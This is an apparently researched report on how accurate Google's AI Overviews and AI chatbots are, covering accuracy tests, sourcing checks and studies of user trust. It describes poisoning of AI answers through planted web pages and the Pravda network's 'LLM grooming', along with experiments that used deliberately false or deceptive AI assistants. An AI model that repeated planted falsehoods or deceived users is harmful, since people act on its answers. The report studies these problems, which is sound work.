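Pranksters were manipulating Google's search results long before Google used language models. In 2005, a search for "miserable failure" returned President George W. Bush's official biography as the top result. People had linked to the biography from their own sites, using those two words as the link text, until Google's system treated the phrase as a description of the page. This was called Google bombing. *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) gives other examples, such as "dangerous cult", which led to the Church of Scientology's website. Google changed its algorithm in 2007 to stop the practice.

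A Google bomb and a planted answer both exploit signals that usually help a search engine. Links often describe the page they lead to, and a page that directly answers a question is often the best source for it. The query "miserable failure" was odd and had no obvious best result, so the pranksters had little competition.

But a Google bomb changed only which page came first. Anyone who clicked the Bush result found an ordinary White House biography with nothing about "miserable failure" in it, and could see that someone had played a joke. A planted answer puts the false statement itself on the results page. It may also take less work, since the Bush prank needed links from many sites, whereas Germain began with one article. Search experts told him that such basic tricks would not have fooled older search engines.

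Google's 2007 remedy is hard to apply here because it looked for suspicious patterns in links, which Germain's hot-dog article did not need. To reject the article, a system would have to detect that a plausible page about an obscure subject was untrue.

### Propaganda written for AI systems

The best-known example of suspected political planting is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites publish millions of articles a year but attract few human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, suggested in early 2025 that the intended audience might be AI systems, and called the practice "LLM grooming", after large language models. The articles could influence a model by entering its training data or by turning up when it searches the web.

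In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It put each story to them in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the story was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false stories in about 33% of 450 replies. Only 56 replies linked to the network's articles.

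NewsGuard chose stories it knew to be false and worded many of the prompts to elicit them, so the 33% figure is not a rate for ordinary use. The figure also does not establish that the Pravda network caused the errors, because other outlets carried many of the same stories and a chatbot could have taken them from there.

Maxim Alyukov and three colleagues made similar criticisms in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review in August 2025. In their own test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, 5% of replies repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claims were disputed. The references clustered on questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered, and the researchers concluded that such data voids explained the results better than successful grooming did.

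Their explanation fits the hot-dog test, but the network can still do harm. The Russian operators' intentions are unknown, but a publisher that produces millions of articles will fill some data voids whether or not it aims at chatbots. A local rumour about the war in Ukraine may matter a great deal to the people searching for it.

In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation in London, published a broader test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. The institute asked the chatbots about the war in five languages and found that about 18% of replies cited sources it attributed to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions designed to elicit pro-Russian material. These figures are higher than Alyukov's partly because they count a wider set of sources, including openly state-run media. A reply can cite a Russian state outlet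 accurately, for example to report the Kremlin's claims.

### The companies' replies and countermeasures

Google told The Washington Post that AI Overviews work well for common customer-service searches. It said it had "taken action" on several of the fake numbers and was working on "rarer queries like these". OpenAI said that many of the pages behind the cruise number seemed to have disappeared, and that ChatGPT can take time to update after a site removes abusive content. Removing fake numbers and the pages that list them does not protect people who call before the removal.

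Google's broader defence is that its AI features use the same ranking and safety systems that keep most spam out of ordinary results. Its spokesman Ned Adriance said this in reply to an accuracy study, according to Popular Science's *Study*, and added that most of the study's examples were searches people wouldn't actually do. That is true of the hot-dog query, but people do look up a cruise line's telephone number or a new boyfriend's name.

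In May 2026, after the BBC's reporting, Google added a mention of attempts to manipulate generative AI responses to its spam policies. Google calls this a clarification of rules it already enforced, so the new wording may not have changed much in practice. PPC Land doubts that enforcement will keep up, since Google has often introduced rules before it had systems to apply them at scale. Google's March 2026 spam update rolled out worldwide in a record 19.5 hours, but Google did not disclose what kind of spam it targeted.

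A spam rule also works best against people who behave like spammers. It could cover Germain's article or a help-line number pasted across dozens of forums. A man who lies about his job on Instagram and LinkedIn looks much like any other user of those sites. Limiting AI Overviews on data voids, which Google already aims to do, would have been better protection against Love. When the only evidence for a claim about someone comes from that person's own profiles, the system could show the links without writing an answer.

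## How often the answers are wrong or unsupported

Screenshots, court filings and journalists' experiments prove that false answers occur but not how often, because nobody counted the correct answers given over the same period. To estimate a failure rate, researchers have to send a system a fixed set of queries and check every answer.

The best figures for AI Overviews come from two tests in early 2026. The startup Oumi, in a test for The New York Times, compared answers with known facts and found that about 9% of the answers were wrong. Xu and colleagues compared answers with the pages they cited and found that 11% of individual claims lacked support. The two percentages measure different faults on different queries, and neither is the error rate for ordinary searches.

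### The Oumi test

Oumi sells tools for building AI models, including models that check other models' output. At the Times's request, it ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 was writing the answers to the most complex questions. It repeated the searches in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. Google's AI Overviews were right 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times article.

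When asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the AI Overview answered 1987, but the museum opened on May 11, 1986. Of the three pages it linked to, one gave no opening date, one was inexact, and the third, on Wikipedia, gave both years. When asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the AI Overview linked to the organisation's list, which includes Ma, but stated that there was no record of his induction. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a third question, which asked for the name of a river to the west of Goldsboro, a city in North Carolina. The AI Overview gave the wrong name, even though Google had found a suitable tourism site.

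Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes how Oumi tested AI Overviews. A program typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the AI Overview and converted the image to text. If no AI Overview appeared, the program waited a minute and tried again, so the test can't measure how often they appear. Another language model, GPT-5, then compared the text with the known answer.

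The grader checked only the fact the question asked about. If an AI Overview gave the right year for the museum but a wrong address, it counted as correct. The share of AI Overviews containing any false statement could therefore be higher than 9%.

Oumi's breakdown of the February round covers only 1,609 AI Overviews, for about 37% of the 4,326 questions, because the company kept only those whose links all led to a specific passage that its program could find. Of these, 91% were correct. The margin of error for a sample of that size is below two percentage points, but the AI Overviews that Oumi left out may have been better or worse than the ones it kept.

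### SimpleQA and the objections to it

The questions came from SimpleQA, a test OpenAI published in 2024. Google spokesman Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Webb responds to other critics, who objected that one AI system was grading another.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built the test. Paid workers wrote short questions with a single answer that would not change over time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A second worker answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched. To make the test hard, writers could use a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was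 wrong.

To check the answer key, OpenAI gave 1,000 of the questions to a third worker. The automatic grader marked 56 of this worker's answers as wrong. The researchers read all 56 and attributed 15 to the grader, 13 to the worker and 28 to the test itself, so they estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. In one case, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

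*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google researchers, found more problems in SimpleQA, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. After cutting the set to 1,218 questions, the researchers compared sources and removed another 145, or 12%, because the questions were ambiguous or the sources disagreed. That share is four times OpenAI's estimate, but it probably overstates the problem in the full set. In earlier steps, the researchers had favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and models are often marked wrong when the answer key is at fault.

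If 3% of the questions are faulty and Oumi counted all of them against Google, the true accuracy in February was about 94% instead of 91%. Google's objection could therefore explain a third of the measured errors, or more if OpenAI's estimate is too low. It does not explain the improvement from 85% to 91%, because Oumi used the same answer key both times.

Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version are within about 3% of each other. That similarity understates the effect of the corrections, because Haas and colleagues also made the corrected version harder. When they resolved conflicting sources and allowed a range for numerical answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score without web search rose from 54.0% to 58.4%. It fell to 55.6% when they then removed the easiest remaining questions.

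The AI grader is a smaller concern. When OpenAI's researchers read 300 graded answers, they disagreed with only two of the grades. But the grader does worse on long replies. Haas and colleagues found that it graded inconsistently when a reply added extra information, gave an approximate number or stated that the information did not exist. AI Overviews often add extra information, and the answer about Yo-Yo Ma stated that the information did not exist. Oumi checked a small sample of the grades by hand, but Webb gives no error rate for the correctness grader.

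Google is right that SimpleQA differs from ordinary searching, since few people look up facts such as the founding date of a Colombian town. It is less clear whether this makes AI Overviews look less or more accurate than they are. The questions are harder than usual because their writers chose them to make GPT-4 fail. But they are also clearly worded, and each had at least two websites that gave the answer. Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of them. These features should help a system that can search the web, whereas OpenAI designed the test for models answering from memory.

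SimpleQA leaves out some kinds of questions that people ask in real searches. In late 2025, Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a news story about the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan and asked Google when it had happened. The AI Overview answered that there were "no credible reports" of Hogan's death, just above a Daily Mail headline about it. SimpleQA could not include this question because its answers had to be settled by the end of 2023. It also has no questions with a false premise, such as the one about a reporter's nonexistent husband.

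The error rate for ordinary searches could thus be lower or higher than 9%. In a test published by Google, Gemini 3 on its own gave incorrect information 28% of the time. Google says AI Overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results, which is consistent with Oumi's figures.

The February result also comes from a model that Google has begun to replace. *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (Schwartz, 2026) reported in November that Google had extended Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer model, to more of its paying subscribers in AI Mode. Accuracy rose by six points between Oumi's two rounds, so the current rate may be higher than 91%.

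### Whether the links support the answer

Oumi also tested whether the linked sources supported each answer, using its own model, HallOumi++, to compare each sentence of an AI Overview with the cited passages. The Times reported that the links did not fully support 37% of correct answers in October and 56% in February.

Webb gives the same two percentages, but for only the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable AI Overviews from both rounds. Webb's percentages are shares of all 158 answers, not just the correct ones.

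| Result | Gemini 2, 158 questions | Gemini 3, same 158 questions | Gemini 3, all 1,609 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 11% | 6% | 9% |
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% | 52% |

The share of correct answers that were unsupported rose from about 42% to 60% on the 158 questions. It was 57% in the larger February sample, so the newspaper's figure of 56% is close to right for Gemini 3. The size of the increase is much less certain, because with 158 questions a 19-point rise has a margin of error of roughly 11 points. Support for the answers probably got worse on these questions, but perhaps by far less than the headline figures imply.

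Oumi's method also understates how well the links support the answers. Most links in AI Overviews lead to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi gave its checking model only that passage. A claim therefore counted as unsupported even if the next paragraph confirmed it. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may have used other text from the same pages, or pages that Google did not list.

The published check on HallOumi++ is small. On 25 correct AI Overviews, people found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. With so few cases, the true false-positive rate could be as high as one in nine. Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result, since Webb's article advertises the company's tools for building similar checkers.

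### When an AI Overview appears

Xu and colleagues took their queries from Google Trends, a public service that lists popular or rising searches. Every day from March 13 to April 21, 2026, their program collected the trending American queries in 19 categories and ran each one in a fresh browser with no search history. The 55,393 searches covered 32,608 different queries, because many came up on more than one day.

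An AI Overview appeared on 7,583 of the searches (13.7%). The rate is 16.0% if each distinct query has equal weight.

The average share of searches that produce an AI Overview depends heavily on the mix of queries. Sports made up 51% of the searches, and only 9.8% of those produced an AI Overview. The rate was 46.1% for hobbies and leisure, 26.6% for health and 7.5% for politics. It also changed with events, reaching 32.1% on the day of the Artemis II launch.

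The wording of the query made an even larger difference. Google showed an AI Overview for 64.7% of queries that began with a question word, compared with 9.5% of the others. For queries beginning with "how", the rate was 84.3%. Longer queries also triggered one more often, even when they were not questions.

These rates cover trending searches made from one data centre in Virginia. Such searches may include too few of the obscure or personal questions people ask on an ordinary day, and nobody outside Google knows the rate for all searches.

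The text of an AI Overview also changes from one search to the next. Xu and colleagues compared 17,867 pairs of searches that used the same query on different days. In 95.9% of pairs, either both searches showed an AI Overview or neither did. When both showed one, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the set of links was identical in 0.24%. Some of these differences reflect changes in the news, but anyone checking someone else's screenshot will usually see different text.

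### Checking 98,020 claims

Next, Xu and colleagues saved the full text of each AI Overview and downloaded the pages it cited. They used Grok 4.1 Fast, a language model from xAI, to divide the text into claims of one fact each. An AI Overview about the 2026 NFL draft yielded 13 claims, including the draft's dates and city, the start time of each round, and the channels that would show it.

In a separate step, the same model compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages and gave it one of five labels. Oumi's model, by contrast, was given only the highlighted passages. Several of the examples below appeared earlier in this account of how errors arise.

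| Label | Meaning | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 82,933 | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader or less exact terms | 4,271 | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars end around 10:30 p.m. |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages contradict each other | 1,367 | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film |
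| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2,609 | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | 6,840 | 7.0% | AXS sells Coachella tickets |

The researchers counted ambiguous, incorrect and omitted claims as unsupported. These made up 10,816 of the 98,020 claims, or 11.0%. Claims that no cited page mentions were 2.6 times as common as claims that a cited page contradicts.

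The 11% is the share of claims that were unsupported, not the share that were wrong. The researchers had no answer key, so they could not measure an error rate. An unsupported claim may still be true, and sources can support false claims, such as the advice to eat rocks.

The figure is probably too high for two technical reasons. One is that the researchers did not download posts or videos from YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and similar sites, so a fact that an AI Overview took from a YouTube video looked unsupported. To see how much this could matter, they assumed that whenever an AI Overview cited such a page, the page supported all of the overview's claims marked "incorrect" or "omitted". This reclassified 5,658 claims as supported and reduced the unsupported share to about 5.3%.

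That assumption is very generous, since it counts even claims that another cited page contradicts as supported. If the unread pages supported only the claims marked "omitted", the share would be about 6.7%. The data therefore suggest a rate of roughly 5% to 11% for these queries, provided the checking model did not miss many unsupported claims.

The other reason is live data. For a query such as "weather today", Google takes temperatures and wind speeds from a data feed. The researchers' program often saved the cited forecast pages hours or days later, after the numbers had changed. The checking model then marked correct temperatures as contradicted or missing. Only 48.2% of claims in the climate category, which includes weather, counted as supported, compared with 94.8% in health. Pages about school closures caused the same problem.

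Weather has little effect on the overall share of unsupported claims, however, because the climate category had only 128 AI Overviews. If these contained an average number of claims, leaving them out would reduce that share from 11.0% to about 10.3%.

People checked the model's work on both of its tasks. To check how well it extracted claims, two annotators, one of them the paper's first author, read 100 AI Overviews and the 1,379 claims the model had taken from them. Only 24 claims were faulty, but the model had missed 273 facts, about one in six of the facts in the Overviews. The main results leave out these missed facts, which might be better or worse supported than the claims the model extracted.

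The annotators then reviewed 100 of the model's labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. They agreed with all 60 labels that counted a claim as unsupported, so the model rarely called a claim unsupported when the text it was given supported it. In both disagreements the model had been too lenient, and one of them was among the 20 "clear" labels. Since "clear" covers 85% of all claims, the total would rise noticeably if even a small share of those claims were unsupported, and 20 examples are too few to rule this out.

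### Why 11% of claims affects 58% of answers

Although 89% of claims had support, 58.1% of the AI Overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. This is possible because an AI Overview makes about 13 claims on average, and any one of them can be unsupported. For example, if ten AI Overviews made 13 claims each and six of them contained a total of 14 unsupported claims, 11% of the claims would be unsupported, but 60% of the AI Overviews would contain at least one.

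Unsupported claims cluster in certain AI Overviews, which partly explains why fewer AI Overviews contain one than would if the claims occurred at random. If each of 13 claims independently had an 89% chance of being supported, all 13 would be supported in about 22% of AI Overviews, and the other 78% would have at least one unsupported claim. AI Overviews with any unsupported claims had about 2.5 on average. Fewer than half the claims were supported in 2.7% of all AI Overviews, while in the median AI Overview 93% were.

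A reader who wants a single fact, such as the start time of the draft, faces something like the 11% rate, but the 58% matters more to someone who relies on the whole answer, such as a set of instructions.

That 58% is close to Oumi's 56% largely by coincidence. Oumi counted only about three claims per AI Overview and judged 33% of them unsupported, while Xu and colleagues counted 13 and judged 11% unsupported. Oumi's higher failure rate per claim was offset by its smaller number of claims, so the shares of imperfect answers came out similar.

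Several differences could explain the gap between 33% and 11%. Oumi's questions were more obscure. Its checker received only short passages and judged whole sentences, which may contain several facts. If a sentence contains three facts and each has an 11% chance of lacking support, about 30% of such sentences will fail, which is close to Oumi's result. Finding out which difference matters most would require applying both methods to the same AI Overviews.

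Both tests still suggest that AI Overviews normally have some flaws in their sourcing. The 58% figure would be lower if the unread social media pages supported the claims in question, but Xu and colleagues don't calculate how much lower.

### Estimates of wrong answers per hour

After the Oumi test, several news outlets multiplied the error rate by the number of Google searches. The Times reported that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, put the total at up to 225 billion false summaries a year.

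Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. The number of wrong answers depends on how many of those searches show an AI Overview, so the table uses three possible rates. It also includes a 6% error rate, because Oumi's 9% would fall to 6% if a third of the errors came from a faulty answer key.

| Searches with an AI Overview | AI Overviews per hour | Wrong at 9% | Wrong at 6% |
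|---|---|---|---|
| All | 571 million | 51 million | 34 million |
| Half | 285 million | 26 million | 17 million |
| 13.7% | 78 million | 7 million | 5 million |

The Times's figure of "tens of millions" requires AI Overviews to appear in a much larger share of searches than the 13.7% that Xu and colleagues measured. Chandler's 225 billion a year is exactly the total if half of all searches show an AI Overview and 9% of those overviews are wrong. If 13.7% of searches showed one, the total would be about 62 billion.

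These totals are all estimates. The 9% comes from SimpleQA, and the 13.7% comes from American trending searches, half of them about sports. Multiplying the two assumes that searches that trigger an AI Overview are as difficult as SimpleQA's questions, and that searches in every country resemble the American sample. The totals also count a wrong date for a museum the same as a wrong dose of medicine.

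Google's size also makes large totals of wrong answers unavoidable. If the feature appeared in 13.7% of searches and was wrong 1% of the time, Google would give about 780,000 wrong answers an hour. Judging whether the feature makes people better or worse informed requires knowing how often the same people would have reached a wrong answer using the ordinary results. The Decoder notes that the Oumi test did not address this.

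Google could end the guesswork about how often AI Overviews appear by publishing how many it shows. It has begun to give website owners some related data. Southern (2026), in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*, reported on December 1 that Google's tool for site owners now shows clicks from its AI features separately and will add an "AI impression share" figure. That figure may help owners see how often their sites appear in AI answers, but one site's share does not show how many AI answers Google gives in total.

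### Chatbots and other search tools

Most of the evidence on other products concerns news, and much of it is old. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, DeepSeek, and two versions each of Perplexity and Grok. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked it to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

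When asked to find the source of a quotation, the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity's free version did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. The tools seldom expressed doubt, and Gemini and Grok 3 often gave broken or invented web addresses. Finding a quotation's source is a much narrower task than answering a question. The test also predates several generations of models, so its main value now is historical.

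The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a broader test, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists graded 2,709 replies on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant added its own opinions.

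The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the replies. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% and included missing links and links that did not support the text. Significant accuracy problems, including altered quotations, affected 20%. This 20% is the closest figure to a share of wrong answers, although the 45% is often quoted as an error rate.

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its replies, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%. Most of the difference between Gemini and the others came from sourcing. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini treated one of the broadcaster's comedy segments as news, changed a quotation from it, and linked to an unrelated video from The Telegraph.

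Some questions were much harder than others. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of replies about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The death toll was changing as reports came in, while the number of host countries was fixed. SimpleQA consists entirely of questions with fixed answers, which is a reason to doubt that Oumi's 91% would hold for news.

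The EBU's method may have inflated the sourcing problems. Each question began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which ordinary users rarely add. An assistant that found nothing suitable from Radio France might have cited something unsuitable. The broadcasters are also not neutral, since they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. Still, professional journalists who knew the stories graded the answers for accuracy, which is an advantage over a test that relies on an AI grader.

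In the BBC's part of the study, 37% of replies had significant problems, down from 51% in a similar test it published in February 2025. The assistants probably improved, though the BBC also changed its method between the two tests. Over the same period, refusals fell from 3% of questions to 0.5%. An assistant that refuses less often has to be more accurate to keep the number of wrong answers from rising.

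The EBU was still quoting the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The figure was based on replies that were by then more than a year old, and the companies had released newer models.

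## What readers do with the answers

A false answer harms someone only if that person reads it, believes it and acts on it. Accuracy tests, such as the one in which about 9% of AI Overviews were wrong, don't measure any of these steps. Other researchers have studied whether people open the sources, how far they trust an answer and what they decide after reading a wrong one. Most of these studies cover only one or two steps.

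### Clicks on links and sources

The strongest evidence on clicks is a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on a desktop computer and paid them to keep a browser extension installed for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for one group. For a second group, it hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent a third group to AI Mode. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure whether anything had changed.

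When an AI Overview appeared, users made 0.38 clicks per search to outside websites, not counting advertisements. When the extension hid it, they made 0.61, so the overview reduced clicks by 38%. The share of searches that ended without such a click was 72% with the overview and 54% without it, an increase of 33%. In the June 2026 revision, according to PPC Land, the reduction in clicks is 39.8% and the increase in searches without a click is 34.5%. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no overview, which suggests that the extension itself did not change people's habits.

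More than half of these searches ended without a click even when there was no AI Overview. Many people were already relying on the short extracts under ordinary links.

Overviews affected clicks only when they appeared at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. But Google chooses the position, so queries with an overview at the top may differ from the others in other ways.

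Few readers open the pages that an AI Overview cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which tracked a panel of American users, found that users clicked a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. The study was observational, so part of that gap may come from the kinds of questions that trigger overviews.

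A reader who does not click a link may still doubt the answer, ignore it or check it elsewhere. But very few readers click, even though a single click would have exposed an error such as the claim that Artemis II orbited the Moon.

### What people say about checking

People say they are more careful than the click data suggest. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Of those surveyed, 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers about their own habits, 75% said they check the output at least some of the time, and 13% said they always do.

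The two findings can both be true. The survey covered generative AI in general, including chatbots that people use at work. Someone who checks one answer in twenty could count as a checker, and people may also overstate how often they check. About a quarter said they compare the output with other sources. Some do this with a Google search, which may now return an AI Overview.

Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. As Kelley and colleagues point out, this fails when an answer contains only errors that are hard to spot. For example, a museum's opening date doesn't look suspicious if it is wrong by one year. Others don't check because they trust the tool, consider the task unimportant or think checking defeats the purpose. One respondent wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step".

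The researchers also asked people to mark words they liked or disliked in sample notices. The phrase "AI can make mistakes" drew about 1.5 favourable marks for each unfavourable one, while "Verify the results" drew four. The researchers advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings and to tell users how to check. But the exercise measured which wording people liked, and a warning they dislike could still make them more careful. Three of the five researchers work for Google, which has to decide what notices to show, so an independent test of behaviour would be more persuasive.

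### What makes an answer seem trustworthy

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested which features of an answer make people trust it. In January 2024, they collected Google's AI-generated answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. They showed the answers to 4,927 Americans, randomly divided into six groups. One group saw the text presented as AI-generated, and another saw the same text presented as an ordinary featured snippet. The other four saw the AI version with an added feature, such as links. Participants rated each answer on five seven-point scales, including accuracy and completeness, which the researchers averaged into a trust score.

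Readers trusted the AI version only 0.04 points less, and one of the statistical checks did not confirm the difference. They were also slightly less willing to share it with a friend, by 0.14 points. Telling readers that a machine wrote the answer therefore did little to make them more cautious.

Li and Aral found that adding links to answers raised trust by 0.09 points. When they replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one, trust did not measurably fall. People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each question, but Li and Aral found no evidence that they noticed the bad ones. Noticing was hard, since a reader had to open the one faulty link among several. But few people open the links in real searches either, so a bad source can add as much credibility as a good one.

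Highlighting had a larger effect. One group saw answers with well-supported statements marked in green and doubtful ones in orange, or with only the orange marks. Highlighting lowered average trust by 0.16 points, and trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange marks than for those with both colours. Readers do respond when a warning points to a particular sentence. But the green marks did not raise trust above that of a plain answer, and the study did not test whether readers got better at telling true statements from false ones. A warning that makes people doubt everything equally would also lead them to reject correct answers.

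Two of the nine answers were wrong. Google's answer on how governments can fight inflation recommended higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about deflation. Its answer on adult vaccines recommended a booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26, although the page it cited gave a much wider age range. Every group saw the same text, so the experiment can't show whether the errors made readers trust these answers less.

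### How one-sided summaries change opinions

A summary can also influence readers through what it leaves out. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 Americans a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had 12 results for its topic, with four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms. Every fact in the summaries also appeared in the results below them.

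Participants then rated their attitude to the product or practice on a six-point scale. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who read about benefits were 0.38 points more favourable and those who read about harms were 0.40 points less favourable. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which researchers usually consider a small effect.

Summaries about harms also shifted people's intentions by 0.35 points and their support for related policies by 0.34 points. Summaries about benefits had no statistically significant effect on either. Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes only.

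The researchers deliberately made the summaries one-sided, so the results do not show how often Google's overviews push opinion in one direction. Participants could not click the results. They also answered immediately afterwards, so the effect may fade over time. The experiment does show that a one-sided answer, like those AI Mode may give about iguanas as pets, can shift readers' opinions.

### Decisions after a wrong answer

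*Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a real search with a false answer. The researchers gave each of 261 people one of three medical questions: whether antioxidants help female subfertility, whether melatonin helps jet lag, or whether traction helps low back pain. According to the medical reviews the researchers used as the answer key, only melatonin works. Participants could type any query and open any result. One group saw ten links, and another saw the links below an AI Overview that the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer.

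With links alone, 65.9% of people answered correctly, compared with 43.2% of those shown the false overview. Both groups were equally confident, at 5.3 out of 7. The false overview also seems to have discouraged reading, since 64% of people who saw it opened at least one result, compared with 85% with links alone.

Across the whole study, people who opened a result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who opened none. More careful people may be more likely to click, so opening a page may not account for all of the difference.

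A third group saw the false overview along with a chatbot that taught people how to judge sources but would not answer the question. In this group, 52.2% were right, not a statistically clear improvement. They spent about three minutes chatting, and one participant told the chatbot, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you". They also opened fewer results than any other group.

Wrong answers also make people less likely to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, chosen because the language model nearly always got them wrong. In the experiment most like an AI Overview, with 853 people, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, and the share of "I don't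 know" answers fell from 35% to 1%. When people won ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, it fell from 39% to 7%.

Having money at stake made people somewhat more careful, and the share of correct answers among those who saw the AI advice rose from 7% to 14%. In an earlier experiment in the series, without money at stake, access to AI advice cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9.

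Confidence rose in the film experiment but not in the medical one, probably because the comparison groups differed. In the film experiment, people without AI advice had only their memories, while in the medical one, people without an overview still had ten links to read. Having any plausible answer may make people confident.

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) tested how helpful and deceptive AI assistants affected people's accuracy on questions about videos. The helpful assistant improved accuracy. In the last round, the researchers replaced it with a deceptive one for some participants without telling them, and accuracy fell to around 20% among those who had not watched the relevant part. The two earlier rounds of honest help may have made them less careful.

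The film experiments charged participants at most ten cents for a wrong answer, and the medical experiment used an imagined situation, so they provide little evidence about what people do in their own lives. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which over 80% of pregnant women said that online information had a medium to very high influence on their decisions about pregnancy. Only 42% said they had checked it with a doctor. The survey covered online information in general and relied on self-reports, but it suggests that many people act on what they find.

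### Whether readers end up better informed

Ordinary links mislead people too. In the medical experiment, a third of the people who had only links got the answer wrong. The extracts under the links gave only "yes" as the answer about twice as often as only "no", although the right answer to two of the three questions was no.

That experiment had no group with a correct overview, so it measured the harm from wrong answers but not the benefit from right ones. With links alone, 65.9% of readers reached the right answer, compared with 43.2% of those shown a wrong overview. If 9% of overviews are wrong, a rough calculation suggests that readers as a whole would do better with overviews than with links if more than about 68% of those shown a correct overview reached the right answer. That is only slightly higher than the rate with links alone.

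It probably would, given how strongly the false one influenced people. But the 9% comes from a different set of questions, and higher average accuracy could still leave people worse off if the remaining errors were more serious.

Agarwal and Sen found that at the end of the two weeks, people with and without AI Overviews gave nearly identical ratings for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it, all about 4 out of 5. People in the AI Mode group gave lower ratings, but the extension had forced them to use it for every search, even when they wanted a particular website. The ratings reflect how people felt about searching, and someone who reads a fluent false answer may be as satisfied as someone who reads a true one. The survey did not test what people had learned.

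Some earlier research measured learning or performance. Bink and colleagues cite a study in which people who had a chatbot alongside ordinary search learned more by the end of the task, though they used the search results less. Li and Aral cite randomised comparisons of ChatGPT with Google and of generative with conventional product search, but object that such experiments can't separate the effect of AI from differences in the information each tool supplied. That matters for a study of trust, but if the question is which tool leaves people better informed, those differences are part of the result.

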